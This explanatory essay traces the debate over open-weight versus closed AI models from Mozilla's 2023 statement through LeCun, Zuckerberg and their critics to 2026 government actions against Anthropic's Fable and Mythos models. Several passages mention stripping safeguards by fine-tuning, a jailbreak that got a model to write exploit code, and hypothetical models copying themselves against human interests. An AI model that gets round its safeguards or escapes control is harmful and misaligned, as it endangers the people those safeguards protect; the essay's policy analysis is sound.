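# The open-source argument that closed AI models concentrate the power to misuse AI

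## 2023: Mozilla's joint statement and Yann LeCun's warning

Advocates of open-source artificial intelligence (AI) argue that limits on downloadable AI models leave the most dangerous capabilities with a few companies and the governments that can command them. Supporters of such limits mainly want to keep these capabilities from *lone actors*, meaning individuals or small groups who would use AI to cause serious harm but lack the resources of a company or a state. The open-source advocates reply that lone actors are the smaller danger. This argument appeared publicly in autumn 2023 in Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* and in posts by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

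### Weights, and what release gives away

The dispute is over access to a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers send their requests there. The journalist Billy Perrigo observed that people can talk to OpenAI's and Google's systems but cannot access their workings. Because every request goes through the developer's computers, the developer can record or refuse it, close the customer's account, add a safeguard quickly, or switch the model off.

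An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. (People often call such models "open source", though the developer may withhold the training data and code.) The developer can't use any of the powers just listed on those copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of these models, stresses that nobody can recall released weights and that users can get round the built-in safeguards, for instance by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model a little further on their own examples. Removing safeguards this way takes little skill or money. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosts thousands of variants whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by the research institute IISD (2026), also finds that misuse of open-weight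 models is harder to prevent and trace.

The advocates value this same loss of control. Newspapers and ministries that hold their own copies of a model can keep using them if the developer changes its prices or terms, or stops offering the model. The developer cannot see what they ask the model, and it cannot police anyone's copy, including a terrorist's.

By autumn 2023 this had become a question for governments. Meta had released Llama 2, a free model. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* described it as about as capable as GPT-3.5, the system behind the original ChatGPT. Critics worried that such releases would help people with disinformation, cyberattacks or bioterrorism. On 30 October President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and on 1 and 2 November the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023),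 which two signatories of the joint statement wrote a week later, fairly describes what was at stake for open models. The order told the US Department of Commerce to collect views on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely accessible weights. At the summit there were hints of support for licensing large language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots.

Neither event restricted any releases. The advocates were reacting to the prospect of restrictions, and licensing worried them most. A licensing authority would presumably ask developers to show that they can prevent misuse, and a developer who has published a model's weights can't promise that.

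### What the Mozilla signatories claimed

The joint statement is less than a page long. It calls for openness, transparency and broad access, then concedes that malicious people can abuse open models and ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. The signatories answer that proprietary technology has the same problem, and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. Their evidence is the general history of software, which applies only partly to AI models. When someone finds a security hole in an open-source web server, the maintainers publish a fix and most users want it, but a criminal with a copy of an AI model has no reason to install the safer version.

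In the statement's best-known line, the signatories call the idea that tight, proprietary control is the *only* path to protection from society-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Because of the word "only", one can reject this idea and still think that some models should stay closed. The signatories openly say they disagree about how developers should manage and release open-source AI.

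The signatories mention power in only one sentence, where they write that history shows a rush towards the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power "in ways that hurt competition and innovation". Their concern is that governments could do economic damage by regulating hastily. They never say that a government might abuse AI or order a company to do so. Their three aims fit this narrower concern: independent research into what AI can do and how it causes harm, more public scrutiny (partly by helping regulators to adopt monitoring tools), and lower barriers for new companies.

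The statement may be restrained because such a wide range of people signed it. They include Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, the security expert Bruce Schneier, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group. Some signatories had a financial interest in the outcome, such as Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral and an investor from the venture firm a16z. The digital ministers of France and Taiwan also signed, and serving ministers were unlikely to sign a text that warned against ministers. More than 1,500 people had signed by 7 November 2023, and a copy saved in December 2025 shows 1,821 names.

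Mozilla's president was more specific about the mechanism. In *AI Insight Forum*, a submission to US senators, Surman (2023) warned that a restrictive licensing regime would turn a few dominant companies into AI's gatekeepers. He also wrote that some companies use talk of openness as a facade for their own interests, and that regulators should remember that not everything labelled "open" is open. He told the senators to be sceptical of anyone who wants to regulate only the applications of AI and leave the underlying models alone, which is more or less what LeCun, who also signed Mozilla's joint statement, was arguing for.

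### LeCun's stronger claim

LeCun's opinion carried weight because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the work on neural networks that underlies modern AI. In September 2023, he testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee as a Meta employee. He said that AI would develop better in the open than inside a handful of companies, but allowed that not every model can or should be open (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). He was blunter a month later, when he told the Financial Times that premature regulation of research would lead to *regulatory capture*, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. He attributed the calls for regulation to a "superiority complex" among companies that trusted only themselves with AI, The Decoder reported in *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's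 AI optimism is overblown*.

The fullest statement came from LeCun on 29 October, in reply to Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. Tegmark had written that "snark and corporate lobbying" could not refute the case for that risk. In his reply, which a forum thread titled *Regulate Us!* reproduces, LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying massively and attempting regulatory capture. He made a lesser accusation against Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio, that they were giving ammunition to those who wanted a ban on open research. If they succeeded, he warned, "a small number of companies will control AI," which Tegmark himself would consider a catastrophe.

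LeCun's argument does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith, and in another post from those weeks, part of a collection on Hugging Face, he granted that Hassabis, at least, was sincere. He also held that closed laboratories cannot stay both closed and ahead for long, because people change jobs and take ideas with them, and that open models would soon be unbeatable. If so, a free market would wear down any concentration, and only regulation of research could lock it in. That explains why he directed his criticism at regulators and those who frightened them. His later experience fits the theory poorly. In January 2026 he told British parliamentarians that Meta, once a leader in open systems, had lost ground over the past year, even though nobody had banned open weights.

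The same post describes a second mechanism, which has become the main one over the years. LeCun expects people to get nearly everything they read through AI assistants. If open-source AI disappears, he argues, a few companies on the US West Coast and in China will control those assistants, and therefore people's "digital diet". He developed the point in 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that no assistant can be unbiased, so people need many to choose from, just as democracies need a diverse press. Since only a few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch, some of them must publish their models so that others can adapt them to their own languages and values. He mentioned a project to make Llama 2 speak all 22 official languages of India.

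### The replies

Hassabis answered within two days. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* has him denying any attempt at regulatory capture and sorting the risks into near-term harms such as deepfakes, misuse by bad actors, and the long-term problem of keeping very capable systems under control. Misuse, he said, was a question of how far the systems spread and who gets access to them. That is the lone-actor worry, and LeCun's post had not dealt with it. (Hassabis has gone on seeking oversight: in July 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported, he proposed a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.)

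The AI researcher Andrew Ng had said that large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to escape open-source competition. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. This shows that not everyone who warns of extinction is protecting a business, but it doesn't answer LeCun's charge, because LeCun had said that Hinton and Bengio were helping the closed companies "inadvertently".

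Hinton's other reply was to LeCun's question about whether Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, could have taken over if it had been open source. Hinton jokingly proposed open-sourcing nuclear weapons too, because, in the version DailyAI reproduces, the good guys "will always have bigger ones than the bad guys". LeCun objected to the nuclear comparison on the grounds that bombs exist to destroy cities while AI exists to amplify human intelligence. That difference in purpose doesn't settle Hinton's point about defence. He was mocking the assumption that the well-meaning majority will always be stronger, and that strength is enough to protect them.

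Bengio shares LeCun's concern about concentrated power, but he wants regulation to prevent it, while LeCun expects regulation to cause it. Bengio rejected the charge that Altman and others were trying to control the industry through regulation. He told Business Insider that who controls powerful AI is the central question for democracy, and that ChatGPT had made him worry more about concentration of power, which he called the "number two" problem after existential risk. In the same interview, he urged governments to listen to independent voices as well as to companies. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Kate Crawford discuss the urgent need to regulate AI* describes a conversation in which regulation is presented as a way to avoid concentrated power.

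### How dangerous are lone actors?

In early 2024, TIME asked LeCun about people who would use open models to cause harm. He cited a RAND Corporation report as showing that current models did not make it easier to plan a biological attack, and said the information they provided could be found with Google. He told Fridman that getting a recipe is easier than doing the laboratory work, which needs skills no chatbot can supply. LeCun was arguing that the *marginal risk* of open models, the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools, was near zero. But he added that "future systems are a different story", and the models of 2026 are far more capable than the ones RAND tested.

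LeCun argued that good AI would defend against the misuse of those future systems. He said open release would speed up progress for everyone, people with bad intentions would lag behind, and it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", much as societies have police and armies. Perrigo, who interviewed him for TIME, objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun pointed to the United States, where the police legally have that monopoly but many people own powerful weapons. Perrigo asked whether that was going well, and LeCun replied that guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't support his argument, because wide gun ownership has not made Americans safe from guns.

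### The same view, without Meta

In 2023 Meta, LeCun's employer, stood to gain if other companies built on Llama, and he told Fridman that giving the model away cost Meta little because its revenue comes from advertising and business customers. One could therefore suspect him of arguing for his employer, but there is evidence that the conviction was his own. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* recounts his story of weekly debates among Meta's leaders over whether to open Llama 2, in which he argued for release. He has also kept the view since leaving Meta. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, raised $1.03 billion on the bet that large language models are the wrong route to intelligent machines, Fortune (2026) reported. He still has an interest of a kind in open models, since a founder who thinks language models are a dead end loses nothing if they become free.

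LeCun ranked the risks the same way in 2026. In January he told the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of British parliamentarians, that the capture of information by a few companies through proprietary systems was "the biggest risk I see", according to CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026). He asked the group to regulate uses of AI that affect people's rights, but not research. In June he told the United Nations' Open Source Week that the dangers of cyberattack and bioweapons were "very widely overstated", according to the transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). He compared limiting access to AI for security reasons to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century. He also said that language models can invent new things in two fields, mathematics and coding. Their ability in coding complicates his view of cyberattacks,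 because breaking into computers is largely a matter of code. Since 2023 he has answered that the same skill helps defenders.

By then LeCun was also proposing Tapestry, a federation whose partners would train one shared open model by exchanging updates to its weights without sharing their data. He said he had tried and failed to get Meta's leadership to play a large part in such an effort. In July he endorsed Konwinski's (2026) essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, which holds that a company in control of access to the most advanced AI can start to think of itself as the technology's governor. LeCun called concentration "by far the biggest danger".

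### The argument in five steps

Put together from its various versions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Restricting open release leaves advanced AI with those who can build it.
2. Those builders are few, and governments can command them.
3. Misuse by these companies and governments can do more harm than misuse by a lone actor.
4. Open release lets other people check them.
5. Restriction therefore trades a smaller danger for a larger one.

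LeCun provides the first part of this argument. If only a few companies can train a large model, a rule against releasing models leaves everyone else with none of their own to run or adapt. Surman makes the same point about licences when he warns of gatekeepers.

Neither the Mozilla statement nor LeCun's posts of October 2023 claim that governments can command the companies that build AI. When LeCun brings up governments, he usually describes them as worried about depending on foreign companies, as when he told Fridman that France would never let three West Coast firms control its citizens' digital diet. He also considers hostile states, imagining that Vladimir Putin's propaganda machine tries to talk to every American voter and that the voters' own AI assistants filter it out like spam. He doesn't describe a state pressuring its own country's AI companies.

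LeCun says that concentrated control is worse than anything a terrorist might do with AI. But he told Fridman that dependence on a few companies endangers democracy even if they are well-intentioned, so the harm he has in mind is hardly misuse. The Mozilla signatories make a weaker claim and don't compare concentrated control with terrorist misuse.

Supporters of open models have used "check" to mean several things. The Mozilla signatories meant scrutiny. Surman's example was that researchers used open models to develop a method for testing the safety filters of popular closed chatbots, though the method also revealed a way past the filters, so attackers can use it too. LeCun meant partly that alternatives should exist, so that no company's assistant is the only one, and partly that good AI can defend against bad AI. Mark Zuckerberg expanded this second idea into a theory of the balance of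 power in his letter of July 2024. Such a defence works only if the defenders' AI is about as good as the attacker's. That is plausible when the attacker is a lone actor with a downloaded model, but much less so when it is a company that keeps its best model to itself, which is the case the argument was supposed to cover.

Only LeCun makes the comparison on which the conclusion depends. The argument holds only if a restriction would add more expected harm from concentrated power than it would prevent from lone actors. LeCun can be confident that it would because he puts the harm prevented close to zero. He regards extinction scenarios as "preposterous" and fears about bioweapons as exaggerated. Someone who shares his fear of concentrated power but is more worried about catastrophe can accept every other step and still favor restriction.

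## 2024: Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument and its first critics

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, then probably the most capable open-weight model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an accompanying letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He promised that open release would mean "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", a line that TIME quoted. LeCun had been making the same point for a year, and Zuckerberg returned to it in an August 2026 essay, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. What was new in the letter was a passage on safety, in which he tries to explain why making models widely downloadable would make the world safer, even from people who want to misuse them. His reasoning, the *balance-of-power argument*, is that AI is safest when many people have it, because they can then check one another.

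### Harm that nobody intends

Zuckerberg first separates unintentional harm, where a model does damage that nobody running it wanted, from intentional harm. His examples of unintentional harm range from bad health advice to models that copy themselves or pursue some goal to humanity's detriment. He thinks most worries about AI are about unintentional harm, and that open models are safer in this respect because more people can examine them.

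This repeats Mozilla's argument from the history of software. Outsiders did gain the ability to test Llama 3.1 for themselves. But eight months earlier, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) had explained why scrutiny achieves less with AI models than with ordinary software. Researchers often can't locate the cause of a fault in a large model, their repairs tend to be partial, and developers who have built on the old version may never switch to the new one. Most outside scrutiny also comes too late for the runaway-model scenarios, because it starts after release, when nobody can recall the weights.

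### Search results as the baseline

Zuckerberg writes that models learn from information already on the internet, so the starting question for intentional harm is whether a model helps someone do more harm than a quick Google search would. This test of marginal risk is reasonable for a model that only repeats facts, but much less suitable for one that makes things or helps a user correct mistakes along the way.

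Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) had shown in February, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, how much marginal risk can vary. (One of the 25 authors worked at Meta and another at Mozilla's AI company.) The researchers ask anyone who warns of a danger to identify the threat and the people behind it, establish how much of the harm already happens and what defences exist, and only then look for harm that open models add. The analyst should also estimate how easily new defences could cope, and state any assumptions. The researchers compared seven earlier studies with this list and found six incomplete. As they acknowledge, that doesn't make those studies wrong, but the studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk to society.

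They then worked through two cases. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and the researchers knew of no evidence that any had succeeded with an open model. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and then run it on a laptop, whereas the developer of a closed model can refuse such requests. Such images had already harmed people. A search engine would have been a useless baseline for this risk because it only finds existing images.

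A week after Zuckerberg's letter, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, answered the question that President Biden's executive order had raised. After gathering 332 public comments, NTIA concluded in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. On chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it found that no model of the time, open or closed, helped more than the internet already did. It added that future models might, especially if they became much better at reasoning in several steps. Models have since done so, so the finding applies only to mid-2024.

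NTIA also defined marginal risk more strictly than Zuckerberg, counting a risk only if it exceeds each of the risks posed by closed models, by search engines and other technology, and by weights that are already public. The last condition makes sense for a regulator, because banning a model achieves little when an equally dangerous one is already public. But it allows risk to build up gradually. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by 5 per cent, each increase would look minor, and the total risk would end up about 63 per cent higher. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a level of tolerable risk before measuring the increments.

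NTIA also admitted that evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after the model's release. Its partial remedy was to watch the best closed models, since open ones would probably match them within months or years. The lag between closed and open models would then serve as a warning period. Zuckerberg would like that lag to disappear, because his theory of defence depends on everyone having models of a similar generation.

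### Can larger actors check smaller ones?

Zuckerberg next concedes in the letter that individuals may one day use AI to devise entirely new harms from public information, but argues that if AI is widespread, "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". He writes that Meta already does this on its social networks, where its powerful AI systems catch people who use weaker ones. As long as the models are similar, he argues, governments and institutions with more computing power will be able to check bad actors with less.

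An invented example shows where this works. Suppose a defender with 10,000 chips and an attacker with 10 both run the same model to look for a particular flaw in a piece of software. Suppose also that one chip would need 10,000 days on average to find the flaw, with the same chance of success each day. The defender will take about a day on average and the attacker about 1,000 days, so the attacker finds it first only about once in a thousand times, entirely because the defender has more chips.

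The defender still has to fix the flaw. If writing the patch and installing it on people's computers takes another 30 days, the attacker's chance of finding the flaw in time rises to about 3 per cent. Doubling the defender's chips would barely reduce that chance, because patching now accounts for nearly all of the delay. If the software contains 100 such flaws, the attacker can expect to find about three of them before the defender patches them, and may need only one. The defender is much better off than with no model, but past a certain point faster updates help more than extra chips.

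Now suppose that the attacker wants to design a dangerous pathogen, and that the design takes 1,000 chip-days of work. Ten chips finish it in 100 days. The defender could do the same work in under three hours, but this doesn't slow the attacker down, and neither would a million chips. In the software race, the defender wins by finding the flaw and removing it. Here the attacker only has to pass a fixed threshold once. To be of any use, the defender's computing power has to become something that gets in the way, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, earlier detection of outbreaks, or a vaccine. These depend on laboratories, factories and regulators, and they are slow. The attacker has slow laboratory work to do as well, as LeCun points out, and it may well be what stops most attackers. But it would stop them whether or not the defender had more chips. (Dario Amodei of Anthropic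 would also object to the argument on grounds of biology in 2026.)

Social networks are a favourable example for Zuckerberg's argument because Meta can see and delete what people post there, and one missed spammer does little damage. Nobody can monitor what a person does with a downloaded model in the same way.

A lot therefore depends on how much computing power an attacker needs, and Seger and colleagues thought it might be very little. They estimated in 2023 that training the largest Llama 2 model had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while renting the chips to run it cost about $4 an hour. In some fields, they wrote, an attacker might need only a few runs, for instance to find one critical weakness in a country's infrastructure.

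Their more general analysis draws on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who argued that publication favours defence when attackers would probably have obtained the knowledge anyway, when many people can help build defences, and when fixes work well and spread easily. Ordinary software usually meets these conditions. Seger and colleagues expected highly capable AI models to meet them less often, though they called this conclusion tentative and said the balance would vary from one use to another. Kapoor and colleagues' more optimistic finding about software flaws depends on defenders keeping better access than attackers to the best tools. Under Zuckerberg's plan, defenders would have the same models as attackers, and their only advantage would be greater computing power.

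### Who checks the larger actors?

The argument relies on governments and large institutions to check misuse, which is odd for an argument against concentrated power. If similar models and more computing power let the stronger side restrain the weaker one, they do so whether or not the stronger side deserves to win. The side with 10,000 chips could be a government that wants to monitor its critics, and the side with 10 chips could be those critics. Seger and colleagues list surveillance and population control among the misuses of AI, and think authoritarian governments may be the most likely to engage in them.

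The critics would still benefit from having their own copy of a model. They could use it without a company reading their requests or a ministry ordering the company to cut them off. LeCun wanted them to have this independence, but it doesn't let them restrain anyone.

Zuckerberg opposes exclusive control of AI by a few companies and by rival states, but he doesn't oppose state power as such. He wants America's leading AI companies to work closely with the US government and its allies. His letter doesn't address the fear that Washington might one day command those companies.

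### The theft argument

Zuckerberg's last safety argument is that closing American models, as some people propose, would not keep them from rival states, above all China. He says that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from making theft difficult. He argues that a world of closed models would leave the best ones with a few big companies "plus our geopolitical adversaries", while start-ups and universities would lack access to them.

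This was a judgement about security in 2024, and companies can improve their security. If they learn to protect their weights, adversaries will no longer get closed models, and only Zuckerberg's complaint about a few big companies will remain. Even poor security makes a rival less likely to obtain a model than publication does. Suppose a rival state has a 60 per cent chance of stealing a particular model. Publishing the model raises the state's chance of obtaining it to 100 per cent. Keeping a model closed disadvantages American users without any benefit only if theft is nearly certain and quick.

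A spy agency that steals a model has little reason to share it, so lone actors still wouldn't have it. The theft argument therefore gives no reason to publish a model whose main danger is misuse by lone actors.

He also expects openness to give the United States and its allies a lasting head start. But rivals can download an open model on the day of its release. Any lead would have to come from something they can't download, such as chips, engineers or an unreleased model.

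### What Meta gained and what it kept

Zuckerberg is frank about Meta's own interest. Apple's rules and fees for iPhone apps limited what Meta could build, he writes, and he doesn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He hopes outsiders will build a set of tools around Llama that Meta can use. Since Meta doesn't sell access to models, giving them away doesn't undercut its revenue as it would for closed developers such as OpenAI. TIME called the letter "a deft political move". Meta's interest in open models doesn't make the argument wrong.

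Meta also kept more control than the words "open source" suggest. Under the *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024), any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before the release must ask Meta for permission, which Meta can refuse for any reason. Anyone who uses Llama to improve another model and distributes it must put "Llama" at the start of that model's name. Users who sue Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property lose their licence. Meta can also end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and they must then delete the model.

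Meta's Llama 3.1 licence let developers use Llama to improve other large language models, which the previous licence had banned, according to *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison. This permitted *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The change did not make the licence open source in the usual sense. *Case-in-Point*, a post on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, notes that the organisation had already rejected the Llama 2 licence and describes the changes since then as minor.

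Meta's July 2024 terms for Llama 3.1 prohibited uses including warfare and espionage. This fits badly with the letter's reliance on governments to check bad actors. A defence ministry that respected the terms could not have used the model for military defence, while an attacker would have ignored them. Kapoor and colleagues had already noted in February that developers struggle to enforce such rules once they have released the weights.

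### How far open weights spread power

Scholars' larger objection is that open weights leave most of the power with those who already had it. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of training the Llama 2 family at around $6 million, for 3.3 million hours of chip time. For Llama 3.1, Meta reported 39.3 million hours on newer chips. Few organisations can afford this much computing, and fewer still have the data and the staff. David Gray Widder and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that Seger and colleagues quote, observed that even the most open AI does nothing to extend access to the resources needed to build a model from scratch, and that developers make highly significant choices while building one.

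Seger and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "democratising" AI. Open release helps most with participation in development, because outsiders can study and modify the model. It helps somewhat with letting people use AI and share in the profits. It helps least with public control over how AI is governed, because downloading a model does not give people a say in what a company trains next. Meta alone decided to publish Llama, for example. Seger and colleagues also expect the original developer to get some of the benefit, since it can adopt outsiders' improvements and hire people who already know its tools. Zuckerberg cites this benefit as a reason for Meta to publish.

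Kapoor and colleagues are more favourable, and they identify a kind of power that open weights do spread. A closed model's developer alone decides, for every user, what the model will and won't do, while an open model lets others make that decision for themselves. They also expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build products on models, but not among suppliers of chips and computing power. In July 2024, NTIA accepted that open models take some control of the market away from a few large developers. But six months later, the *International AI Safety Report* listed open models' effect on market concentration as a key gap in the evidence.

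Seger and colleagues suggest other ways to share control, such as releasing models in stages, giving vetted researchers deeper access, and letting a trusted operator run a risky system for everyone's benefit. For example, a drug-discovery model could stay closed while the medicines it helps to find go to anyone who needs them. Taxes or binding pledges could spread the profits. To share control over the companies themselves, they propose citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards, or a trust that holds a "golden share" on the public's behalf, which can outvote all other shares. Governments could also require authorisation before a company releases a large model.

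These proposals suggest how the public could influence what companies build, a question Zuckerberg leaves open. But most of them work only as long as a company or a government consents, and advocates of open models distrust both. Seger and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they warn of "independence by permissions", where outside researchers do good work but the developer decides what they may look at. A licensing authority would be the kind of gatekeeper that Surman feared.

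A developer can't withdraw a model once it is public, and none of the alternatives offers that protection. But it covers only models already published. Llama's users still needed Meta to train and release the next one, and within about a year Zuckerberg was warning that the company might have to hold some models back (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

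## 2025 to June 2026: how companies and governments used their control

When LeCun and Zuckerberg first made their case, the abuse of closed models was mostly a prediction, but by mid-2026 there were events to test it against. A developer who keeps a model's weights private can *withhold* the model from some or all people, *alter* how it behaves, *watch* what its users ask, and *use* it alone or with chosen partners while others can't. Once people have downloaded an open model, the developer can no longer withhold or alter their copies or watch what they ask. The developer gives up exclusive use only if it publishes its best model.

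Governments can borrow these powers by putting pressure on the developer, as the US government did in June 2026.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave only a limited group of organisations access to its Mythos model, for defensive use. Mythos was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company thought a wider release too risky. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access by early June.

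On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a newer model. It released Mythos 5 only to trusted partners and put Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, on general sale. If a customer asked Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's system passed the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

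Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause seems to have been a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, said that the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that he had declined (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026).

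Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested other models and found that all of them could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. No developer can yet prevent every *jailbreak*, or way round a model's safeguards, so the company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these conclusions. There were also other reasons to doubt Fable's safeguards. On the day of the launch, a tester at Britain's AI Security Institute had reported "substantial progress" towards a jailbreak that would work for most purposes.

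The legal basis was uncertain too. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought it plausible on its face that export law could cover a model, but far from clear that using one over the internet counts as an export, since the weights never leave the developer's computers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. At least one customer sued. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, later told Congress he had not needed other departments to approve the letter.

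On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. While the controls were in place, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials earlier pre-release access to its most capable models and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and misuse. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The government had first used Anthropic's power to withhold the models, and it then gained some influence over how Anthropic altered them and some of what Anthropic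 learned by watching users. OpenAI limited its own new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners after only a request.

This case fits the open-source advocates' argument almost perfectly. After an official sent one private letter, a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people became unavailable worldwide within hours. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. A hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept its access. Kessler also told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the government's officially voluntary scheme for testing models before release.

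But if the officials were right about the danger, being able to act quickly was the whole benefit, and they would not have had it with open weights. After three days of downloads, Lutnick could have told Anthropic to take the files down, but he could not have reached the copies. The export rules might not have helped him either, because they exempt software that is already widely distributed.

The value of that remedy depends on the marginal risk. It was apparently worth very little for Amazon's technique, since people could already do the same thing with a downloadable model. But Fable differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If someone had found a general way past Fable's safeguards, the ability to withdraw it could have mattered a great deal.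 The case for keeping that ability is therefore stronger than the case for the way Lutnick used it. Anthropic wanted Congress to define the power in a fair and transparent process and didn't ask for its removal.

### When the developer refuses the government

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its contracts with the department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

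Amodei refused, and in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) he argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a massive scale. He also thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He said officials had threatened to make Anthropic remove its safeguards by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. This threat is the clearest example of governments' power to command the companies that build AI, the step in the open-source argument that LeCun and Mozilla had left out.

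Hegseth instead punished Anthropic by declaring Claude a "supply chain risk" on 3 March, a label that no American company had received before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which a senior official, Emil Michael, gave reasons for the label. He wrote that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights" and might even stop its software from working. He also mentioned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, but Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

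Michael worried about depending on a model that its supplier could alter or withhold. The French politicians who called the June order a "wake-up call" had much the same worry about Washington.

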